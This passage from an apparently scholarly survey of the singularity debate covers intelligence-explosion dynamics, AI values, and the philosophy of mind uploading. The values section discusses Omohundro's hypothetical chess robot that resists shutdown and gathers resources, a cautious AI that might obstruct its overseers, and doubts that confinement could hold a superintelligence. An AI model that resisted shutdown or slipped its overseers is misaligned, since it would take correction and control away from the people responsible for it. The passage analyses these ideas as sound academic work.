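Improvement is continuous in the equations, but in practice a laboratory designs a system, trains it, tests it and starts again. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can approach infinity at a definite date.

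To reach infinity by a fixed date through finite improvements, a process has to complete infinitely many cycles before that date, so the cycle times must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. If no cycle could be shorter than a week, for example, a year would contain at most 52 cycles, and 52 finite improvements add up to a finite amount, however large each of them is. Times that halve with every cycle, as in the speed explosion, have a finite sum, but times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on do not. If the times shrink fast enough, even adding the same amount in every cycle is sufficient to reach infinity.

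Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. He expects automation to shorten them until they reach a floor. Growth may then be exponential at a much faster rate than before, and eventually level off.

This counts against Bostrom's curve but not against Chalmers, because growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in finite time. A system that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on is about 310 times better after a year, but its growth curve has no vertical asymptote.

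Ord also points out that whether growth becomes infinite depends on the whole curve, so measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule it out. This applies to evidence on both sides. Thorstad had objected that Chalmers's Turing example was local, but so are estimates of *r* from the recent history of software and the 18-fold fall in semiconductor productivity.

### How much of the research machines do

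In the model, machines do all the research, but in reality they so far do only part of it. Ord lists some early steps, which he calls minor: AI systems have found better methods for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices (the tables of numbers that neural networks run on), helped write code for new AI systems, and run experiments to improve existing ones.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks shows why the share of work that people still do matters so much. If machines did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest continued at its old speed, the whole would go only a third faster. If machines did 99% of it, the whole could go at most a hundred times as fast as before.

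*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives its conditions for an explosion from how fast laboratories are automating AI research, so it doesn't have to assume full automation first. That speed can be observed now, but even measuring it well would not give a value for *r*. Estimating *r* would require comparing the growth in research effort with the resulting improvement in software, and separating that improvement from the effect of more chips. Ord also suggests that governments might require laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

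### Where growth could stall

Thorstad had suggested that algorithms might already be close to optimal because mathematicians and computer scientists had worked on them for so long. Experts had studied matrix multiplication for decades, yet an AI system still found the improved method on Ord's list. This is a small counterexample, though one such discovery doesn't show how much more algorithms can improve.

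Ord describes several limits that could stall an intelligence explosion. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make much poorer use of a chip than some other kind of program would. Training data may lack information about some subjects, especially knowledge that people can't put into words. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems.

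Chalmers's conclusion can still hold despite these ceilings if the lowest is above the level of AI++. If neural networks on silicon chips stall below that level, the machines would first have to invent a better kind of chip or program, using the intelligence they had already reached.

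## Values and the prospects of a good outcome

If machines become superintelligent, what happens to people will depend largely on what the machines value. Chalmers asked how to make a good outcome more likely, and first separated two senses of "good". An outcome has agent-relative value if it is good for particular people and those they care about. It has agent-neutral value if it is good from a standpoint that favors nobody. Ending disease and poverty would be good in both senses, and destroying all sentient life would be bad in both.

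Replacing humanity with nonhuman machines would plausibly be bad for us, but anyone who thinks that more intelligent and complex lives are worth more could still welcome an "objectively better species". Chalmers said there was a case for this view but did not endorse it. The view implies that a genius's life is worth more than an average person's, a standard that few people apply to one another. It also assumes that the machines have lives that can go well or badly, which Chalmers's behavioral definition of intelligence doesn't guarantee.

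### Hume and Kant

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that rationality does not settle what to value, so a being can be as intelligent and rational as you like and still have any values at all. Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. Chalmers thought that this old dispute might have enormous practical consequences:

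- On Hume's view, greater intelligence doesn't make a machine any kinder. Its designers have to give it good values, but its successors won't reject those values merely because they are more intelligent.
- On Kant's view, if intelligence goes along with rationality, a superintelligent machine might reject its designers' values as irrational. People would have less control over it, but its values might be better than theirs. An intelligence explosion could then bring a "morality explosion" with it.

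Chalmers leaned toward Hume's view but was not certain of it, and he did not argue for it at length. He was sure engineers could build at least limited systems that keep their goals separate from their reasoning. He also saw several gaps in the Kantian hope. Intelligence may not require rationality, or Kant's kind of rationality may already include morality, in which case a machine could be highly intelligent without being rational in Kant's sense. But Chalmers doubted that every AI must separate goals from reasoning, and he wasn't sure that people do.

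Even if Kant is right about rationality, a machine that pursues a terrible goal with great skill still counts as intelligent on Chalmers's definition, and it is just as dangerous. A perfectly moral machine might not spare us either, though Chalmers presumed it would. If replacing humanity were better from a neutral standpoint, a machine that cared only about that standpoint might do it.

### Human-based AI and a cautious start

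Chalmers recommended starting with human-based AI if possible, by emulating or enhancing human brains. Such systems would probably share the basic values of the people they came from. Human values are imperfect, but at least we understand the imperfections. This route might also let people become superintelligent themselves, by uploading. He based the recommendation on human self-interest, and thought it unclear whether human-based AI would be morally preferable to a better species.

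In a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox give a reason to doubt that familiar values are necessarily safe. Social constraints keep much of human behavior in check, and an emulated person who became far more powerful than everyone else would lose them. Yampolskiy and Fox warn that having more power than any tyrant could corrupt such a mind.

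Machine learning has overtaken brain emulation, and systems that learn from human writing are neither clearly human-based nor clearly nonhuman. They absorb a great deal of information about what people value, but that does not mean they share those values.

Chalmers considered two kinds of goal that designers could give a nonhuman AI. A machine that valued the fulfillment of human values might change our values to ones that are easier to fulfill, while one that valued the same things we do might compete with us for them. He also would not expect humans to survive in the long run if a powerful machine valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence.

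He also suggested a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which the first systems assign a strong negative value to creating successors, an example of what he elsewhere calls a motivational defeater. People could then study each generation before deciding whether to build the next. Chalmers called the plan "very far from foolproof". A system that refuses to create a successor might still improve itself, as Good had pointed out about the machine in the science fiction story. Designers would also have to specify whether the system objects only to creating successors itself or to anyone creating them. If it objects to anyone creating them, it might try to stop the people studying it. Chalmers also recommended observing early systems in virtual worlds, though he doubted that confinement could hold a superintelligence.

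### A nanny and a contract

In the symposium, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people that would detect and prevent attempts to build other such systems until people understood the risks better. Chalmers objected that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time engineers finish a nanny at one level, others will probably have built an ordinary system at the next level, and the nanny will be obsolete. A worldwide project with far more resources than any rival might avoid this, but Chalmers doubted that countries could coordinate well enough, since a single breakaway project could ruin the plan.

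The objection is strong if the nanny can rely only on its intelligence. A nanny that already controlled most of the world's computing power might hold back a somewhat more intelligent newcomer. But a nanny with that much control would be dangerous if its values were wrong, so the proposal doesn't avoid the problem of values.

Robin Hanson hoped to rely on law instead. He compared the conflict between people and machines to the ordinary conflict between generations, in which the old want to keep power and the young want to take it. Older generations could use legal contracts to pay younger ones to preserve certain loyalties. He had argued in 2009 that it matters more for AI systems to obey the law than to share our values.

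Chalmers replied that the young are not vastly more powerful than the old. He argued that people might have too little to offer the machines, and that the machines might have little reason to respect human law. He pointed to what happened when invading societies met indigenous ones. He had also remarked in 2010 that the machines' own laws might protect us no better than our laws protect ants.

Hanson's proposal is more plausible if many machines of similar power appear together. Yampolskiy and Fox thought that a superintelligence would gain little from cooperating with people but could gain from cooperating with its peers. Such machines might want contracts and property rights among themselves. They would still need a reason to extend those rights to people, and that depends on their values, as Chalmers said.

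### What a rational machine would do

The second part of the Springer volume takes up these values in more detail. Steve Omohundro, who ran an AI company called Self-Aware Systems, argued that even a harmless-looking goal can lead to harmful behavior. He assumed that a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

*expected utility of an action = the sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (utility of the outcome)*

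Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. Suppose it would win 1,000 more games if it kept running and none if someone unplugged it. If resisting has a 10% chance of success, its expected utility is 100 wins, while accepting shutdown has an expected utility of zero. The robot therefore resists, although nobody gave it a desire to survive. By similar reasoning, it acquires money and computing power, and it protects its goal from changes, because a robot that also valued checkers would play less chess. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to arise under almost any goal unless designers deliberately counteract them.

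Designers could add a penalty for resisting. If resistance counted as 1,000 lost games, its expected utility would be 100 − 1,000 = −900, and the robot would not resist being unplugged. But Omohundro thought it was much harder to anticipate every bad behavior than to describe the good ones. A robot penalized for going within ten feet of a cash machine could rob people from just outside that distance. He preferred to start with limited systems that provably stay within safety constraints, then use them to help design more powerful ones.

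Omohundro argued that machines would be rational in this sense because others can exploit an agent that isn't. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent for each swap. After three swaps, it has what it started with and is three cents poorer. Omohundro expected that a machine able to modify itself would repair such weaknesses.

In the printed comment on Omohundro's argument, Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach, whose 2009 book *Moral Machines* is about teaching robots right from wrong, objected that the selfish utility maximizer of twentieth-century economics is a poor model of both evolution and economic behavior. Even bacteria cooperate, and simple rules of thumb may serve organisms better than elaborate optimization. They also accused Omohundro of assuming that machines will do something just because they can.

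The last charge is unfair, because Omohundro derives the robot's motive from its goal. Cooperation among animals doesn't refute him either, because expected utility theory allows a utility function to include the welfare of others. Allen and Wallach make a stronger objection when they doubt that formal models of rationality describe real minds. Omohundro thought that the drives would be almost as strong in approximately rational systems, but that has to be tested on actual machines. Both sides agreed that such machines need careful design.

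### Specifying what people want

Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm of the Singularity Institute asked whether designers could simply give a machine the right moral theory. They imagined an all-powerful genie that enforces whatever principles it receives, exactly as stated and forever. Familiar moral theories turn out badly:

| Instruction | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Maximize pleasure | The genie fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat one intensely pleasant experience |
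| Minimize human suffering | It painlessly kills everyone |
| Satisfy as many human desires as possible | It rewires people to desire only to lie quietly on the ground |
| Never harm a human | It has no permissible option when every choice, including doing nothing, harms someone |

Muehlhauser and Helm added evidence that people don't know their own values well. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, men looked at pictures of two women and chose the more attractive face. The experimenters sometimes handed them the other picture by sleight of hand and asked them to explain their choice. Very few noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. This is good evidence that people invent reasons for small preferences, but weaker evidence about their commitments to their children or to justice.

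The chapter recommends giving a machine the values people would have if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky had proposed a version of this in 2004, called "coherent extrapolated volition". Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledged that nobody knew whose values to extrapolate, by what method, or whether the results would agree. They suggested that a Christian and a Muslim might come closer together after learning that neither Jesus nor Allah exists. But the example assumes that both religions are wrong, which neither believer would accept. Jordi Vallverdú raised a similar doubt in a printed comment, denying that ethics has universal foundations on which different communities could agree.

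### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean both an AI with deliberately chosen, beneficial motives and the knowledge needed to build one. He rejected the common objection that a powerful AI would rewrite any motives it was given, because being able to change one's motives is not a reason to do so. For example, he would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently doesn't want people to die. A machine might still change its motives by mistake, so he hoped that it could prove each modification safe, much as engineers use software to prove that a chip design is correct. Chalmers regarded provable friendliness as an ideal, but thought it optimistic to expect the first AI to meet it.

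Yudkowsky distinguished two ways AI designers can fail. In a philosophical failure, they choose the wrong aim. His example is an AI that implements communism because its programmers believe communism will make people happy. If they are wrong, the machine will keep pursuing a mistaken means to a good end. In a technical failure, the machine does not pursue the aim they intended. In a possibly apocryphal story Yudkowsky told, a neural network seemed to recognize camouflaged tanks in photographs. It had learned to recognize cloudy days instead, because all the photographs with tanks had been taken in cloudy weather. Similarly, a machine that learned to value smiling faces might behave well while it was weak, then fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles. Bill Hibbard, whose proposal Yudkowsky was criticizing, replied that the tank analogy does not apply to reinforcement learning in general.

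Allen compared Yudkowsky's advice to "buy low, sell high", which is hard to fault but of little practical use. He complained that Yudkowsky ignored recent work on well-behaved autonomous systems and jumped straight to superhuman AI without explaining how it would arise. He argued that different routes to AI would bring different risks.

Allen was right that the route matters. Yudkowsky's hope for proof suits a machine that its designers understand, and researchers only partly understand large neural networks. But his warning about technical failure applies directly to these networks because they learn from examples. Current systems interpret vague instructions far better than the literal-minded genie. This makes it easier to tell a machine what people want, but as Yudkowsky pointed out, the machine may not care what its designers meant.

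### What investors would pay for

Developers may also lack the incentive to choose a safe design. The economist James Miller considered a firm that can fail, build a profitable AI, or set off an intelligence explosion that makes past investments worthless, whether by killing everyone or by making everyone rich. Two of his research plans have these probabilities:

| Plan | Failure | Profit | Explosion |
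|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Reckless | 1% | 1% | 98% |

A small investor choosing between the firm's shares and a government bond can ignore the explosion, because it makes both worthless and the investor cannot change its probability. If there is no explosion, the shares beat the bond half the time under either plan, since 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5) and 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01) are both one-half. A self-interested investor therefore finds the plans equally attractive if the dividends are the same.

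Miller argued that investors might prefer a dangerous design. Suppose that a firm with a working AI can choose between making a profit and setting off an intelligence explosion. If its design would make the explosion wonderful, the owners would choose the explosion, and the shares would earn nothing. If the explosion would be deadly, investors can trust the firm to choose profit. Competition increases the danger, because a firm has less reason to hold back if it expects a rival to take a fatal risk anyway.

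In his printed comment, Hanson called these assumptions extreme, since Miller imagines one public company building the whole system and transforming the world overnight. Hanson thought a private firm was more likely to attempt such a project, and that its controlling shareholder would consider outcomes in which money loses its value. This is a good reply to the argument about small investors, because a controlling owner can change the odds. But even that owner may give too little weight to harm to others. Miller's argument about competition doesn't depend on shareholders, and he applied it to rival armies as well as rival firms.

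## Uploading, consciousness and survival

Even if the machines have good values, people will still need a place among them. Chalmers saw four possibilities for humans in a world with AI+ or AI++:

- **Extinction:** there are no humans left.
- **Isolation:** people and machines have little or no contact, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world.
- **Inferiority:** people share a world with the machines as lesser beings.
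- **Integration:** people become superintelligent themselves.

Extinction is obviously bad for us. Chalmers compared isolation from the machines to a society that shuts out progress elsewhere, and expected many people to dislike it. He thought that living alongside them as inferiors might be unworkable, since they would run far faster than we do, and that it would make our lives much less significant. Inferiority might be more attractive if the machines valued our happiness above all else, but he still preferred to be their peer. The case for integrating with the machines depends heavily on that preference. Plenty of people live contentedly alongside others far more talented than they are, and anyone who could live that way alongside superintelligent machines has no need to integrate.

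Chalmers expected brain enhancement to be only a first stage, so he thought that people who want to keep up will probably have to give up the biological brain entirely. Moving a mind from a brain to a computer is called uploading. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, in *She won't be me*, doubted that it would happen. She expected people to merge gradually with machines instead, and thought they had already begun to, since so much of what they think and write depends on phones, search engines and satellite navigation.

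### Forms of uploading

Three forms matter most for the philosophical arguments:

| Form | How it might work | What happens to the original brain |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive | Technicians freeze the brain, analyze it layer by layer, record its neurons and their connections, and load the record into a computer model | The procedure destroys it |
| Gradual | Tiny robots each learn to imitate one neuron and then take its place, perhaps sending the processing to a computer by radio | It disappears one neuron at a time |
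| Nondestructive | A scanner records the activity of neurons and synapses from outside the skull | It survives alongside the upload |

Below, "destructive uploading" means only uploading that destroys the brain all at once, though gradual uploading also ends with the loss of the brain. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014), which reprints this part of the 2010 article, reports a widespread view that destructive uploading may be feasible first. No scanner good enough for nondestructive uploading was expected soon.

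Chalmers also considered rebuilding a dead person from brain scans, videos, writings and other people's memories. Because human brains are so alike in structure, a superintelligent machine might manage this even with patchy records, but it might not want to. He suggested leaving money in a bank account to pay for the work, though he doubted that the financial system would survive an intelligence explosion. His own plan was to write about uploading, so that someone in the future might reconstruct him "if only to prove me wrong".

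Two commentators doubted that uploading would work. Greenfield pointed out that neurons adapt to new situations, so they are not fixed components. Plotnitsky suggested that an exact copy of a person might require repeating the history of the universe. Chalmers replied to Greenfield that a simulation can include this adaptation, though it will need more detail. Against Plotnitsky, he again argued that an approximate copy would be enough, with errors no larger than the random fluctuations in an ordinary brain. Both replies are good if engineers have centuries to develop the technology.

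Because Chalmers measured intelligence by behavior, the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on whether uploads are conscious or whether anyone survives uploading. An emulated brain could help design a more intelligent machine even if it weren't conscious and weren't the same person as the original.

### Would an upload be conscious?

A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. An upload might talk and work just as the original person did but experience nothing. Philosophers call such a being a zombie, and a person who left only a zombie behind would arguably no longer exist.

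Biological theorists of consciousness hold that no nonbiological system can be conscious, and Block and Searle are sympathetic to this view. Functionalists, including Dennett and Chalmers, hold that the material doesn't matter as long as the parts affect one another in the right way. Chalmers begins his case by observing that nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness or how silicon could. Since we know of no difference in principle between them, he thinks we should presume both can be conscious. This argument is weak on its own, because each of us knows of at least one conscious brain and nobody knows of a conscious computer.

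Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, has a better argument. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. Suppose that surgeons replace a woman's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time. Each chip responds to every signal exactly as the old neuron would have, so the rest of her brain carries on as before. She behaves just as she would have without the surgery, and if she used to say that she was conscious, she still does. Eventually her brain is all silicon. There are three things that could have happened to her consciousness along the way:

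1. It vanished suddenly. Then replacing one part switched off a complete conscious life. If that part was large, the surgeons could have replaced it in ten smaller pieces, and we can ask the same question about those. In the end, either the loss was gradual after all, or a single neuron or something even smaller made all the difference. That is very hard to believe.
2. It faded. Then halfway through, she might have seen only shades of gray while sincerely describing bright reds and greens, and she would have sworn that nothing had changed. She would have been thinking as clearly as ever and yet been badly wrong about her own experience.
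3. It stayed. Chalmers considers this by far the most plausible.

The woman's own testimony is no evidence for the third possibility, because the chips ensure that she will say the same things whatever happens to her experience. The argument depends instead on how implausible it is that someone could be so wrong about her own experience. Some people blinded by brain damage do make this kind of mistake and insist that they can still see. But they also bump into furniture, whereas nothing about the woman's thinking or behavior has gone wrong. So a biological theorist can accept fading only by allowing a much stranger kind of error than any that doctors have observed.

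Chalmers concedes that it is still logically possible for uploading to turn everyone into zombies. He predicts that few people will take this possibility seriously once their friends and relatives have had part of their brains replaced and behave normally. This prediction about what people will believe is probably true, but they would believe the same thing if the uploads were zombies.

The replacement argument also assumes that a chip can reproduce everything a neuron does. If Penrose is right that the brain relies on processes no algorithm captures, an ordinary computer chip cannot do this, and the thought experiment rests on a false assumption.

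The fading qualia argument would show at most that the upload has some experience. To argue that it has the same experience, Chalmers adds the "dancing qualia" case. In this case, a silicon copy of part of the visual system would make ripe tomatoes look blue. Surgeons install the copy next to the original, with a switch between the two. Each time they flip the switch, the tomato changes between red and blue for the patient, who can't notice because both circuits send the same signals to the rest of the brain. Chalmers finds this as hard to believe as fading. He concludes that any two systems with the same causal organization have the same experiences. He thinks simulated consciousness would be real consciousness, just as a simulated computer is a real computer, even though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet.

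### Dennett's charge

Unlike many functionalists, Chalmers also thinks that someone could know every physical fact about a brain and still not know what its owner's experience is like. The philosopher Frank Jackson's example is Mary, a scientist who knows everything about the physics and biology of color but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She seems not to know what it is like to see red. On this view, facts about experience are "further facts", which we can't work out from the physical ones.

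In the symposium, Dennett described Chalmers's article as "a mystery story of sorts". By Chalmers's account, Dennett thought it was only superficially about the singularity and was really about consciousness. Dennett admired the fading and dancing arguments and asked why they had not led Chalmers to Dennett's kind of materialism, on which there are no further facts. If it is absurd that experience could fade while every function stays the same, then experience may be nothing more than those functions. Dennett also offered seven possible explanations for Chalmers's resistance, including faith, fame and Freud.

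Chalmers had two answers. One was that fading qualia would be strange but not logically impossible. The other was that the conclusion of the replacement argument is only that if either neurons or silicon is conscious, so is the other. Whether someone thinks the physical facts about neurons explain experience completely or leave something out, they will conclude the same about silicon.

The second answer succeeds, because an argument that two things are alike cannot settle whether either is fully explained. But it gives no reason to believe in further facts, and for that Chalmers has to go back to Mary and similar cases, which Dennett has never accepted. Chalmers also dismissed the psychological explanations, saying that his reasons are very widely shared. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 62% of the philosophers who answered accepted or leaned toward the view that there is a "hard problem" of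 consciousness, beyond explaining what the brain does, and 30% took the opposite view. This supports his claim and makes a personal quirk an unlikely explanation of his view, although the majority could be mistaken.

### Brown's simulated zombies

Chalmers had long used zombies to argue against materialism. If a perfect physical copy of a conscious person could lack consciousness, then the physical facts do not settle who is conscious. The philosopher Richard Brown tried to show that a materialist could accept such zombies. As Chalmers reports the argument, it has three steps:

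1. Suppose that consciousness is a biological process. Then a perfect computer simulation of a conscious person is not conscious.
2. If the computer also simulates our physics perfectly, the simulated person is a physical duplicate of the original.
3. So the simulated person is a physical duplicate without consciousness, which is a zombie, even though materialism is true.

Chalmers rejected step 2 because a brain is made of neurons, while a simulated brain runs on silicon, however similar the two may look to someone inside the simulation. Brown has therefore described a copy that works the same way but is made of different material. A materialist who thinks biology matters to consciousness can accept that such a copy lacks it without conceding anything about true physical duplicates.

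This rules out the zombie, but it does not show that the simulated person is conscious. Chalmers needs the replacement argument for that. Awret notes that Brown also rejected the principle that the same organization always brings the same experience, so Brown and Chalmers still disagreed about whether an upload would be conscious.

### Would the upload be me?

Even if an upload is conscious and has exactly the experiences its original would have had, the original may not have survived. If a man had a perfect twin, alike down to the last molecule, the twin would have the same organization and the same kind of experiences, but shooting the man would still kill him. The twins are qualitatively identical (exactly alike) but not numerically identical (one and the same), and survival normally requires numerical identity.

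Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. Biological theories require the brain or the living body to continue, while psychological theories require a continuing chain of memories and other mental states, each causing the next. Closest-continuer theorists hold that a person survives as the later being most closely related to them, if the relation is close enough.

Chalmers was more sympathetic to psychological theories but unsure. He set out one argument against surviving destructive uploading and another in favor. He adapted much of the discussion from Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, which considered similar cases involving a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds a perfect copy from new matter. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, likewise argued that uploading raises identity problems no more or less difficult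 than those philosophers already discuss as bodily transfer.

The pessimistic argument starts with a case of nondestructive uploading. Dave has a scan on Monday. On Tuesday there are two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer.

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
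3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

The first premise fits how most people would treat the pair. BioDave would keep the house and the friends, and DigiDave would have to find his own. The second premise relies on the idea that destroying one being can't turn a different being into Dave.

An optimist could deny premise 2, as closest-continuer theorists do, because DigiDave is Dave's closest continuer only if BioDave is gone. But then Dave's survival depends on what happens to somebody else. If the technicians forget to destroy the old body, DigiDave isn't Dave, although nothing about DigiDave has changed. An optimist could instead insist that DigiDave is Dave whether or not BioDave is destroyed. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, and if both of them are Dave, they are the same person as each other, even when one is asleep and the other is playing chess.

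Chalmers preferred the third option, which compares the case to fission, in which surgeons put the two halves of a brain into different bodies and both halves work. Parfit said that the original person is identical to neither resulting person but is related to both in the way that matters. On this view, Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave. The fission reply is consistent and gives Dave a reason to look forward to DigiDave's life, but it reopens the question of whether BioDave or DigiDave should get the house.

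### The argument from gradual replacement

The optimistic argument replaces 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon that works in the same way:

1. Each month, the person after the replacement is the same person as before it.
2. If so, the person after 100 months is Dave.
3. So the person after 100 months is Dave.

Premise 2 follows from the logic of identity, because if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. Someone who denies premise 1 has to say that a small replacement can kill a person. If 1% seems too much, the surgeons can replace one neuron at a time, and everyone survives the death of individual neurons. One could say that Dave survives to a smaller and smaller degree, as if slowly dying. But the body also replaces the brain's matter over the years, and few people think this is slowly killing them.

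Chalmers then speeds up the process. If Dave survives replacement over years, it is hard to see why he would not survive it over hours, with his consciousness continuing the whole time. If he survives it over hours, the same reasoning suggests he would survive it over minutes or seconds. At the limit, the surgeons replace everything at once, which is destructive uploading.

This last stage is much weaker than the rest. The brain has about 86 billion neurons. To replace them all in ten hours, the surgeons would have to replace about 2.4 million a second, which is less than one in 30,000. If they finished in ten seconds, they would replace a tenth of the brain every second, and Chalmers concedes that continuity from moment to moment is less secure at such speeds. The lack of a sharp boundary between slow and fast replacement doesn't show that a person would survive the fast kind. A man can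 survive being lowered from a tenth-floor window over an hour or a minute but would die if he fell, even though no exact speed separates lowering from falling.

The pessimist needs to explain what makes the instant case different, as gravity does for the man at the window. Chalmers thought the best explanation appeals to the intermediate stages. In gradual replacement, each new part joins a working brain that is still mostly Dave's, and this may be how identity passes from the old system to the new one. Similarly, people often think that a ship remains the same ship if its crew replaces every plank over the years, but that a copy built from scratch would be a different ship. Chalmers replied that the question about Dave seems deeper than the question about the ship, which may only be about how to use words.

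He was reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival and said he would be happy to undergo it. He was instinctively inclined to think the same of destructive uploading, but he would hesitate before trying it.

Uploading alone doesn't achieve integration, though, because the upload still has to become superintelligent. By Chalmers's measure, that is like turning a mouse into a human. He thought the original person could survive a complete overhaul if it happened one component at a time and each stage was psychologically continuous with the last. This stretches the original argument a long way, because Dave's mind didn't change at any stage in that version, and here almost everything about the mind eventually does.

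### Jumps and duplicates

The philosophers Susan Schneider and Joseph Corabi doubted that anyone could survive either kind of uploading. One objection in their *Metaphysics of Uploading*, according to Chalmers, is that destructive uploading requires a person to jump from one place to another, which objects don't do. A woman might be in a biological body in Australia at one moment and in a computer in the United States at the next, without passing through anywhere in between.

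Chalmers answered that some things can change location without passing through the space between. Yale moved from Wethersfield to New Haven in the early eighteenth century. If the move took effect by decree, as Chalmers imagined, the university changed towns without traveling along the road. A database can also disappear from one computer and reappear on another.

The university example refutes the claim that no object can jump. But a university can move by decree because its existence depends on rules and agreements, and nobody can move a dog that way. Chalmers considered whether people differ from universities in being fundamental parts of reality, and pointed out that Schneider and Corabi meant their argument to work even for materialists, who deny that people are fundamental. People could still differ from universities in other ways, since dogs and trees aren't fundamental either and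 they never jump. The database is a better example for Chalmers, but a person can jump as a database does only if a person is something like stored information. His reply therefore replaces the question of whether a person can jump with the question of what kind of thing a person is.

Comparing people to information also makes copying harder to deal with. *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory* locates the real problem in the assumption that we could still tell minds apart after reducing them to formal patterns. Two computers can run the same pattern at once, and the pattern doesn't determine which of them, if either, is Dave.

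Schneider and Corabi objected that even gradual uploading involves a jump, at the moment when the computer assembles the data and the new system comes into existence. Chalmers replied convincingly that they had misunderstood the procedure, which has no such moment. The brain is 99% biological and 1% silicon, then 98% and 2%, and so on, with a complete working system at every stage. If the person moves at all, they move one neuron at a time.

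They also argued that if gradual uploading preserves the stream of consciousness, technicians could duplicate the stream by gradually uploading one person to two places. Chalmers asked how the second copy would be connected to the brain during the process. If it only recorded the brain's activity, it would be a backup and not part of the stream. If both copies helped to run the brain, they would form one system. The technicians could separate them later, but that would be fission, much like slowly splitting someone's brain while they are awake. Chalmers concluded that uploading adds no difficulty that fission doesn't already raise.

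He is probably right, and Walker's comparison with bodily transfer supports his view. But philosophers have not agreed on a solution to fission, so knowing that the puzzle is old doesn't help a person decide whether to upload. Schneider and Corabi remained pessimistic about both forms of uploading.

Later authors have argued over whether it makes sense to trust gradual uploading more than copying. Wiley and Koene (2016) call that preference a fallacy in the title of their paper, *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*. In 2025 the philosopher Clas Weber defended the preference in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, published in the same journal that had hosted the symposium. He argues that it is rational to think we can survive gradual replacement but not scanning and copying, and he answers Wiley and Koene's objection. This middle position fits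 the arguments above better than optimism or pessimism about every form of uploading. A selective optimist can accept the case for gradual replacement, which is good as long as the surgeons don't go too fast, and still agree with the pessimist that DigiDave is only a copy.

### Continuity of consciousness

Barry Dainton, another philosopher in the symposium, had a theory that supports this kind of selectivity. On his view, a person survives as long as their stream of consciousness, or at least the potential for it, continues. Gradual uploading preserves this continuity and destructive uploading breaks it.

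Dreamless sleep seems to be a counterexample, since the stream of consciousness stops every night and people still wake up as themselves. Dainton answered that last night's thoughts and this morning's belong to the same person if they would have been part of one unbroken stream had the sleeper stayed conscious all night. A sleeping brain passes this test, but in destructive uploading no working system that could have carried the stream exists between the brain's destruction and the computer's start.

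Dainton also thought that Chalmers had contradicted himself. Chalmers called continuity of consciousness our best guide to survival, yet he was sympathetic to the view that survival is a further fact beyond anything we can observe about bodies and minds, and also to the view that there are no deep facts about survival. On either view, continuity doesn't seem to determine whether a person survives.

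Chalmers replied that the best guide need not be infallible. He could imagine one subject replacing another within a single stream of consciousness. He could also imagine a stream that belongs to one person but would have belonged to two if sleep had interrupted it. This removes the contradiction, but if subjects could be replaced without anyone noticing, even an unbroken stream of consciousness would not prove that a person had survived the upload. Chalmers accepted that if there are such deep facts about survival, philosophy and science may struggle to discover whether a person survives destructive uploading. This is close to Diane Proudfoot's complaint, in the Springer volume, that uploading is a matter of faith.

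### Giving up the self

Chalmers was somewhat more inclined to think that there are no deep facts about survival, only various relations between earlier and later beings, such as sharing a body, memories or a stream of consciousness. On Parfit's moderate version of this view, each of these relations gives us some reason to care about the later being. Chalmers thought a more extreme version was more consistent. We care about memory and continuity because we take them as signs that the same self is still there. If there is no such self, memory and continuity lose their importance, and we have no special reason to care about our own futures in the way we do, though Chalmers added that he found it impossible to stop caring in this way.

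Blackmore believes that a self lasts only a short time, and that each human body produces a great many of them, with gaps in between. She finds this "rather liberating and thrilling", but she still cares about the future. She may decide against a last glass of wine because somebody else would have the headache in the morning, and after gazing out of the window for a while, she thanks an earlier self for the coffee on her desk. She also wants her current projects to succeed and everyone to be happy.

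These are good reasons to be kind to whoever wakes up tomorrow. But most of them apply equally to strangers, so they don't explain why people fear their own deaths so much more than anyone else's. Blackmore would presumably answer that the fear rests on an illusion.

She thinks an upload would not be the same self as the original person, but she also thinks the person who finishes a lunch is not the same self who started it. If the machine can construct short-lived selves as a brain does, things will seem to them much as they seem to us now, so she thinks it is more important to ask whether those selves will be happy. Her view still leaves a difference between uploads and ordinary people, because she attributes the apparent continuity of the self to the body, together with its memories, habits and skills. An upload might keep the memories and habits, but it would lose the body.

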